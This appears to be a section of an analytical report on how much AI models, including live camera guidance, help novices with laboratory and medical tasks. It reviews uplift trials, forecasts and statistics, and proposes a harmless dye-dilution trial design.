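The trial *LIO Visionar Intelligence Enabled Augmented Reality Guidance* tested live visual directions on a task with a clear target. Twelve non-experts and 11 experts aimed a laser at damaged areas of an artificial retina in a model eye, with and without guidance in a headset. Guidance raised the non-experts' accuracy from 65.7% to 81.7% and the experts' from 70.8% to 82.6%. Guided non-experts were more accurate than unguided experts and almost as accurate as guided experts. The guidance also made people slower, which is harmless when they are filling tubes with dye but could spoil an experiment that depends on timing.

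### Why these guides have an easier job than a bench assistant

The software in the ultrasound trials is much narrower than ChatGPT or Gemini and cannot write a protocol or answer a question about one. Kumar and colleagues tested a guide trained on more than 50,000 heart examinations labelled by heart specialists and experienced sonographers. It gives only the name of the current view, the direction in which to move or turn the probe, and a rating of the image. Narang and colleagues used a guide trained on over 5 million examples of how moving a probe changed the picture.

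But these guides are fast. The ultrasound guide in Kumar's trial processes 15 to 30 images a second, so it can correct a movement while the user is still making it. LabOS calls its model only once every 5 to 10 seconds.

The ultrasound picture also contains the information the guide needs. If the probe is in the wrong place, the picture is wrong, so the guide doesn't have to work out the hand's position from video. A surgical simulator has a similar advantage because it can record every movement of the instruments. At the bench, a camera shows the outside of a pipette, and the guide has to infer how much liquid is in it.

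Wrong advice is also easy to undo in ultrasound. If the software points left when it should point right, the picture gets worse, the arrow changes and the user moves the probe back. In the earlier model, this means that h, the chance that a false alarm causes a new error, is close to zero. By contrast, a beginner at the bench who wrongly adds more dye to a tube can't take it out again.

The ultrasound user also doesn't need much of a plan. The standard views are the same for every patient, so the guidance never has to check whether the user has chosen the wrong method. This kind of guidance doesn't correct errors in the plan, but at Los Alamos a beginner had to find or write a workable protocol before starting the lab work.

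The medical trials are therefore good evidence that live guidance can improve how untrained people perform manual tasks, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much a general model would improve bench work today. A guide for the dye series could use the same approach, with readings from a laboratory balance. I expect it would teach pipetting better than a general model with a camera, because it would measure the result directly. But it would be useless for any other skill, so a beginner who wanted help with a whole procedure would need either many such tools or a general model that could read the tools' measurements.

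## What did the largest bench trial of text and photo chat show?

A general model with a camera would have to improve on what beginners already get by typing questions and sending photos. The best measure of that baseline is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. It had 153 participants, compared with ten in the Los Alamos pilot.

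### Eight weeks without a teacher

Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total. Most participants were undergraduates, half of all participants came from biology-related fields, and most scored low on a survey of laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

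The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available later in the trial.

Participants had five tasks. They warmed up with the dye dilution series, then had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself, and measure an amount of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the "core" sequence because together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

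For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the machines. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't get technical help from staff or study the tasks at home. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

This design tested planning and handling together. Giving participants a good protocol, as some trials do, would have removed most planning errors and much of what a chatbot could get right or wrong.

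### Four successes against five

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (the risk ratio), but nine successes are too few to show whether AI made people more or less likely to succeed. The reported P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the nine successful people in the AI group about 76% of the time. If two more people with AI had completed all three tasks, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

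The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that raised success to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one that raised it to about 17%. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

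Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low rates to the requirement that a person succeed at all three tasks, which multiplies the chances of success for each task, as in the earlier success formula. With so few successes, one or two lucky people can change the result substantially.

The chance assignment of people to groups may have affected the result as much as chance at the bench. Multiplying the three success rates together gives about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group, well below the 5.2% and 6.6% who completed the sequence. This is partly because people had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce the virus. But the same few able people also seem to have done well throughout, and one or two more of them in the AI group would have been enough to reverse the result.

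### Where AI seemed to help

The separate tasks give more information because more people succeeded at them:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye dilution series | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
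| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Its lead in virus production may also come partly from its lead in cell culture, since more people with AI qualified to attempt virus production.

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 6 times in 100, just above the usual cut-off of 5. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and met the cut-off (P = 0.025).

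This result calls for some caution because the team tested four tasks after the warm-up and didn't adjust for the number of tests. If the AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower about one time in five. But the people with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with a median of three attempts instead of four. Chance is a less convincing explanation when the success rate, the time and the number of attempts all favour the same group.

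The dye series shows that final success rates can hide the benefit of AI help. Nearly as many people eventually passed without AI as with it, but the median number of attempts was eight without AI and five with it. Half of the AI group had passed after about two days, compared with three for the internet group, though only one of two statistical tests found this difference in speed significant. When people can easily retry a task for weeks, most eventually succeed, and good advice mainly saves them time.

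The AI group had its largest lead in cell culture and trailed only in cloning, which was close to the opposite of what the team had assumed when it chose the size of the trial. It had expected AI to raise success at cell culture only from 53% to 58%, but success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%. Those assumptions were reasonable, because people traditionally learn to judge the health of cells from a mentor, while much of the planning for cloning is done on a computer, where a language model should be most useful.

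After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. Each task's estimate draws on data from the others, and the model accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. Under the same assumptions, the probability that AI helped at all is about 85%.

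If 12% of beginners complete a task without AI, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that about 17% complete it with AI. That gain is modest, and the interval makes a ratio above about 2.6 unlikely. But the team chose this analysis after the main result turned out to be uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, such as starting the task or requesting materials, and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. A model that accounts for this gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that people with AI got further.

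AI therefore probably helped people get started and keep going. That matters to a student, who learns something by getting two steps further, but less to someone who needs a finished product and still doesn't have one. The extra progress might lead to more successes if people had more time, but an eight-week trial can't show that.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them. According to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their median predictions for the core sequence were well above what happened:

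| | Internet only | With AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' errors fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, though the groups were too small for this ranking to be certain. Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating the beginners rather than the AI. They thought nearly a third would succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn.

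These predictions can be used to check whether paper scores understated the help. The forecasters could take into account the strong scores models had already achieved. METR notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If such scores had led the forecasters to expect too little, the gain in the trial should have been larger than they predicted, but it was smaller.

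The trial contradicts the forecast difference in success rates more firmly than the forecast ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 15-point gap between the overall medians and narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 8 points. The overall medians also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which the trial doesn't exclude because the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many extra people would succeed in this trial, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances, because even a large ratio adds few successes when almost everyone fails.

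Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had been too optimistic about the 2025 models, but now they expected very little improvement from later ones.

### Pictures, prompts and videos

The trial shows how beginners behave when they have to ask for help, though it didn't test live guidance. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded a picture, although the training before the trial had covered the models' ability to read images. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the count left out pictures sent to Claude.

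An assistant with a running camera would remove this obstacle, since nobody would have to think of taking a photo. But the trial provides no evidence that more pictures would have helped. Neither heavier AI use nor more uploaded pictures predicted success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI group's disappointment doesn't seem to come from having a harder time overall.

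Both groups preferred YouTube, which led Hong and colleagues to suggest demonstrations or augmented reality. This preference suggests that beginners want to be shown things, which is half of the case for live guidance, but it is not direct evidence for the other half, that they would gain from being corrected.

AISI reports a result that seems to conflict with the trial's. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI describes this result in only two sentences, without numbers, and says it hopes to publish more. If conversation with the model during the work caused the higher success rate, the result would be encouraging for live guidance.

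The two findings may not conflict. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation (a measure of how much use varied among participants) of extra use. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to show that use and success are linked or to rule out a fairly strong link.

Neither result shows what caused what, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the AI. Several things could produce a link, or hide one:

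- A determined person asks more questions and also repeats failed experiments more carefully. Heavy users would then do better even if the answers were useless.
- A person in trouble asks more. In the dye series, someone who passes at the first attempt may ask five questions, while someone who fails seven times may ask forty. Heavy users would then do worse even if every answer helped.
- Someone who gets further has more to ask about. A person whose cells die on the first day has no questions about the second week.

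The problem is worse for pictures, because people tend to photograph things that have gone wrong. Sending pictures could therefore help even if it is only weakly linked to success. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because access to AI was assigned at random. But that comparison only shows the average effect of having access, among people who used AI as much or as little as they liked.

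### The plans behind the failures

In the trial's cloning task, 60 people with AI requested materials. The original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 of those succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have the right plan but to be unable to carry it out. This seemed to support a conclusion many readers could draw when the trial came out, that paper scores were high and bench success low because knowledge isn't enough and beginners lack manual skill.

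In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published a closer look at the same people, based on their conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. The original coding counted this as correct, but a person with both on the bench still has to choose between them.

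The reanalysis was therefore based on what each person used in their last attempt. By that measure, 27 people used a wrong combination of materials, including the 4 already counted as wrong in the original coding. Another 4 had the right materials but used an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

In the original coding, 4 of the 48 failures began with wrong materials and the other 44 looked like failures of execution. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 people, roughly two-thirds, had a plan that couldn't have worked however skilfully they carried it out, and 17 had a workable plan and still failed. The equivalent in the dye series would be that most of the people with badly diluted tubes had pipetted the volumes they intended, but had calculated those volumes wrongly or received bad advice.

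Many of the problems with these plans seem to have come from the models. Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice on it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the original analysis, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it but requested the correct materials at a similar rate, so AI apparently sped up their planning without improving it.

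The participants' questions also affected the results, because the mid-2025 models did much worse with poor prompts, such as those that left out information the model needed. A notebook can't show whether someone followed bad advice or ignored good advice, so the share of bad plans that came from the models is uncertain.

One static test of the specific skill did predict roughly the right result. AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to complete the design from start to finish, which is close to what went wrong in the trial. High scores for troubleshooting and general protocols gave a misleading impression of how the models would do on cloning. So besides showing that paper tests can fail to predict bench results, the trial shows that a high score on one part of the work is a poor guide to performance on another,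 essential part.

### Why 12 out of 29 is an upper estimate

Among the people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the share of all beginners able to do the handwork with good advice could be as high as 41%. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded instead of 12.

The 29 were not a random sample. They had found a workable plan where others hadn't, perhaps because they were more careful, asked better questions or checked the answers, and these habits also help at the bench. The other 31 might therefore have failed more often even with a perfect plan. If all 31 would have failed, good advice would have added no successes, and the rate would be 12 of 60, or 20%. The records can't show where the true rate falls between 20% and 41%.

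Looking only at the last attempt may also push the figure up. A beginner might start with a workable plan, carry it out badly, wrongly blame the plan and switch to a worse one. The reanalysis would count this person under bad plans, although poor handling caused the first failure. Other people may have found the right plan only in the last few days, with little time left to practise it. That would make 41% too low, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

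Even at 41%, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. The reanalysis weakens the claim that manual skill was the main barrier in this task, but manual skill was still a barrier. The reanalysis also covers the cloning task, which depends unusually heavily on computer planning, so the relative importance of planning and manual skill could be quite different for cell culture.

### Would newer models change the result?

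Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that ruined participants' plans in 2025. They conclude that a new trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Their finding is about the quality of advice, and no trial of the same size has yet shown that better advice leads to more successes at the bench.

Improvement on these mistakes also doesn't guarantee good plans in general. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. The models could do most of the separate operations and rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge, but they made errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check.

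With ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. That is much better, but someone has to recognise which of the ten answers is good. An expert can often tell by reading them. A beginner may have to try them at the bench, which takes days per answer, and may then blame a good protocol for a failure caused by a handling mistake. The paper therefore concludes that experts still need to review the protocols.

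These results are compatible because the trial's cloning task was simpler than most real cloning work, and even a nearly correct protocol fails the benchmark. A 2026 model could easily give a beginner the right answer to the trial's problem and still fail most of a harder set.

The earlier success formula implies that better advice should also make live guidance more valuable. In the cloning task, about 48% of the people who requested materials had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded, so 20% succeeded overall. If a live assistant had raised that 41% to 60% by correcting people's handling, overall success would have risen by only 9 percentage points, to 29%. If every plan had been workable and the success rates at the bench had stayed the same, the same assistant would have raised overall success from 41% to 60%, a gain of 19 points.

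## Does a person in conversation with a model do better than the model alone?

A beginner at the bench can fail because the advice was bad, because they misunderstood good advice or because they made a physical slip, and the finished tube often looks the same in all three cases. Tasks on a computer remove the physical slips. They also let researchers compare a person using a model with the model alone, which a bench trial can't do because the model needs someone to run the experiment.

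Zhang and colleagues made this comparison to find out whether tests based on a model's single answer underestimate or overestimate how much the model helps. Such tests might underestimate it because a real user can question several models for hours.

### Up to 13 hours with several models

The study had two groups of biology novices. The first group had ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The second group had 47 people who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

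The tasks came from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Many of the short questions had a 90-minute limit, while the longest task allowed 13 hours. People with AI could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and compare the models' answers. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

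Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight question sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with the internet alone. On a similar test about human pathogens, they averaged 41.3% and 10.4%. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favours the novices in this comparison.

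The exception was the longest task, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left little to search for. A beginner who already has a good protocol may likewise gain less from a chatbot than one who has to find a method.

The scores of people with AI rose during the session on most sets, while the scores of people without it barely changed. This gives some support to the argument about long conversations, because novices benefited more from the models the longer they used them.

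### Large uplift, but often less than the model alone

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. On a test of basic molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The models got one attempt at each of these questions, so many participants would have done better to submit a good model's first answer.

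The uplift from AI looks large compared with the novices' internet-only score, but small compared with what the model's own score would predict. Suppose novices with only the internet would have scored 10% on the molecular biology test. AI then raised their score by about 15 percentage points, to two and a half times what it was. An evaluator who used the model's static score of 49% to forecast the novices' score with AI would have expected a gain of 39 points. That forecast overstates both the novices' score and the uplift by 24 points, because the expected and actual gains are measured from the same internet-only score.

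Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio, concludes that the risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability.

On the human pathogens test, novices with AI scored about the same as the average model (41.3% against 41.1%). They clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation helps more with open-ended questions, which may be right. But the result is weak evidence that a person and a model together can beat the model alone, because the study used only 18 questions from this set and some participants discovered that the questions were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data for this set early to limit the effect of that discovery.

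The participants may also have been better than most beginners at using AI, since some had experience testing models or writing prompts. But most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had less reason to work hard with the models than someone with a real goal.

### Why 4.7 times the odds isn't 4.7 times the chance

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies.

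After statistical adjustment, accuracy in the study rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5, while the odds of success rose by a factor of 4.16. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a chance of about 18%.

The gap between the two measures is small when success is rare and large when it is common. This matters for a result from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology task. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's trends report gives the odds ratio without the success rates behind it, and the same ratio fits very different results:

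| Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio of the two rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 | 7 points |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 points |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 | 28 points |

The AI group could be 4.7 times as likely to succeed as the internet group only if about 21% or less of the internet group succeeded, because the AI group's rate can't exceed 100%.

Any of these rows would be a real gain, and the interval makes chance a very unlikely explanation. But AISI compared people with AI to people without it, not to the model alone. Models could already write feasible protocols on their own in late 2024, so the non-experts may have done worse than the model would have alone. The result is also about what people wrote, so it concerns q, the chance of a workable plan in the earlier success formula.

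### When the public asked about symptoms

In medicine, the gap between models alone and people using them was much wider. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

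When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people with AI but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (1.45 to 2.13), so the uplift on that measure was negative. If a third of the people with AI named a relevant condition, about 47% of the comparison group would have done so.

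AI helped Zhang's novices with specialist biology but didn't help Bean's participants, who were members of the public, with symptoms such as headaches. This is probably partly because Zhang's novices knew almost nothing about the questions, whereas most adults know something about common illnesses and can look up the rest. Zhang's participants also had the whole question in a file, in an expert's words, and could pass it to the model, while Bean's had to describe symptoms in a chat as if they were at home. A beginner at the bench knows very little, like Zhang's novices, but has nobody to write the question, like Bean's participants.

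Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while people using it scored under 20%. They then replaced the participants with a second language model acting as the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a simulated beginner will get stuck where a real one does.

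The conversations took place between August and October 2024, which is a long time ago for AI. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI said its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which it has withdrawn. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better or whether the gap between the models' scores and their users' would widen. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that the team plans to repeat the work in other countries and languages, and over time.

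No such repeat with newer models appears to have come out by early December 2026. A larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI chat with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be public.

### Where the help gets lost

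The transcripts from Bean's study roughly show where things went wrong. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people. The people then included one in their final answer less than 35% of the time. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost afterward. The second loss was larger, though most discussion of prompting is about the first.

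Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, just as a beginner with a dark tube doesn't know that the plunger matters.

A model can recover some of this loss by asking the user questions first. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. Among the 1,228 users who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the interviewing versions' lists were on average 27.57% more accurate. Asking a fixed set of standard questions worked about as well as letting the model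 choose its own. The study scored only the assistant's lists, so it is evidence about what is lost before the assistant makes a good suggestion, but not about whether users then believe it or act on it.

At the bench, a camera would remove much of this problem by showing the model the volume on the dial and the order of the tubes, whether or not the beginner thinks to mention them. An assistant that speaks first could also prompt the beginner for other details. The model could still miss anything that happened before the camera was on, anything too small to see, and the beginner's intentions.

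Several of Bean's participants asked poor, closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress, and got answers about stress. A similar question in the dye series would be "Is my water too cold?" when the problem is how the person is using their thumb. Wording also made a difference. According to Newsmax, one person described the "worst headache ever" and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

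When a beginner asks about the water, an assistant with a camera could point to the plunger instead. If it speaks first, the beginner doesn't have to ask anything. But then the model has to ask the right questions, and models aren't reliably good at that. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. The stronger models failed less often, but in much the same ways, and vague descriptions from patients made the problem worse. Live guidance should therefore reduce the harm from badly chosen questions, but not eliminate it.

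### Spotting wrong answers and following right ones

The other two problems, accepting wrong answers and ignoring right ones, are closely linked. A little algebra shows why a novice's own judgment so often makes the result worse. Suppose a model is right a share m of the time, and the novice would be right a share s of the time alone. The novice overrides a share w of the model's wrong answers and a share v of its right ones. Compared with accepting everything, the success rate changes by:

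Change = (1 − m)ws − mv(1 − s)

The first term is the share of answers that the novice changes from wrong to right, and the second is the share changed from right to wrong. With m = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the change in success is 0.04w − 0.54v, so the novice has to be more than 13 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to break even. If they override half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, which is decent judgment, success still falls from 60% to about 57%. An expert who is right 60% of the time alone would raise success to about 70% by overriding at the same rates, because the expert's replacement answers are more often right.

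(This assumes that the person's own chance of being right is the same whether or not the model is right. It also leaves out hints and corrections that lead the model to a better answer, which is the main way a novice could beat these odds.)

The formula fits Zhang and colleagues' results. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, although 83% of those with AI tried to verify the answers at least some of the time. Checking is hard when everything sounds plausible, and participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

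Bean's participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. One reason a participant gave was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A camera does not help a beginner recognise bad advice, and an assistant that speaks first may make bad advice harder to recognise. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke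 a requirement in their instructions. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about.

The recommendations also took account of people's answers, so part of the effect may come from personal tailoring rather than the questions. Live guidance would involve both questions and tailoring. A beginner who is told "your pipette is set to 100" learns that the assistant can see the bench, and may then trust its next remark too much. Most of Zheng's participants also thought they were careful, and 143 of the 180 said they always or often checked details when using AI.

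In an earlier pilot, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one recommendation that broke a requirement and another that misreported its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the misreporting. Errors are easier to notice at the bench, because wrong advice about a dilution eventually produces a tube of the wrong colour. But by then the beginner may have used up the materials, and still has to work out whether the advice or the pipetting was wrong.

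Live guidance can help more when people ignore good advice. A chatbot can recommend mixing each tube but cannot check whether the beginner did it. An assistant with a camera can detect that a tube is still unmixed and repeat the advice while there is time to act on it. The tendency to accept more and check less also helps here, because it lowers v as well as w. In the example above, a novice who overrode half as many answers of each kind would succeed slightly more often, about 58% of the time.

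That calculation depends on the model being right most of the time, and live video guidance may not yet be. In the earlier illustration of a four-hour session, only about one warning in nine was genuine, so a beginner who trusted every warning would usually be interrupting sound work. A beginner who learned to ignore the warnings would miss the genuine ones too, so frequent false alarms could bring back the problem the camera was supposed to solve.

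## How could the effect of live guidance be measured and allowed for?

Researchers could use dye and water to test whether a live assistant's good warnings outweigh its bad ones.

### Eight groups and a row of tubes

Suppose novices make a short series of tenfold dye dilutions, and pass if every tube is within 5% of the correct strength. Half of them, chosen at random, get a sound protocol that mixes 100 microlitres of dye with 900 of water. The other half get a flawed protocol that mixes 100 microlitres of dye with 1,000 of water. Anyone who follows the flawed protocol exactly makes a first tube about 9% too weak and fails.

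Each person also gets one of four kinds of help, again at random. Some have only the paper protocol, some have text and photo chat, and some have live AI. The rest have a human expert who watches and talks to them through the same camera and earpiece as the live AI. The two plans and four kinds of help make eight groups, in what statisticians call a factorial design.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
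|---|---|
| Chat against paper only | The gain from a model that the beginner has to ask |
| Live AI against chat | What the camera and unprompted speech add |
| Human expert against live AI | How much more help the same video link could carry |
| Sound plan against flawed plan | Whether the help repairs the plan or only the handling |

The chat and the live AI have to use the same underlying model, unlike at Los Alamos, where the team changed the model and the medium together.

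These invented success rates show why the plan has to vary too:

| | Paper only | Text and photo chat | Live AI | Human expert by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 40% | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Flawed plan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 80% |

Live AI does 10 percentage points better than chat when the plan is sound and 10 points worse when it is flawed. This may be because, with a flawed plan, the live assistant keeps people to the 1,000 microlitres written in the protocol, while some people in the chat group ask the model to check the protocol before they start. Chat and live AI both average 40% across the two plans, so a trial that didn't separate the results by plan would show no difference. A trial that gave everyone a sound plan would make live AI look better than it is for people who have to find their own protocol.

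The human expert's results show how much of the shortfall comes from the video link. If 85% of people succeed with the expert's help and only 60% with the live AI's, the camera evidently shows enough for much better guidance, and a better model could close most of the gap without new equipment. If only 60% succeed with the expert too, the likely causes are a poor view, the lack of touch or the difficulty of correcting someone's thumb position by voice, and a more capable model would probably add little.

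An AI assistant could outperform the expert, since experts differ and software can watch for hours without tiring. But an expert responds faster than an assistant that receives video in ten-second segments. The organisers could delay the expert's voice by ten seconds in some sessions to find out how much of the gap between expert and assistant comes from speed.

Forecasters who know the static scores also have to predict the trial's results before it starts, so that the organisers can learn whether those scores understate the help that live guidance gives. Forecasters did this for the Active Site trial, and METR recommends it. The dye series mainly tests handling, so the organisers would need to repeat the exercise with a harmless task that depends more on planning.

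### What to record

An instrument can measure the strength of the dye in each tube, and the person running it shouldn't know which group a tube came from. The organisers should record success at the first attempt separately from eventual success, because most people who can retry for long enough will pass, regardless of what help they have.

Completion alone doesn't show why a kind of help worked. To find out, two people could watch the recordings and mark every error, with the assistant's voice muted so that its warnings don't influence them. The organisers can then count how many errors the assistant caught in time and how many of those the beginner repaired. They also need to count the errors that beginners in the paper-only group caught and repaired, because beginners catch some mistakes without an assistant.

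False alarms need to be counted separately, along with how many the beginner obeyed and how many of those spoiled a tube. Together, these counts supply the four numbers for which the earlier success formula used invented values: the share of errors caught, the share repaired, the rate of false alarms, and the chance that a false alarm causes a new error.

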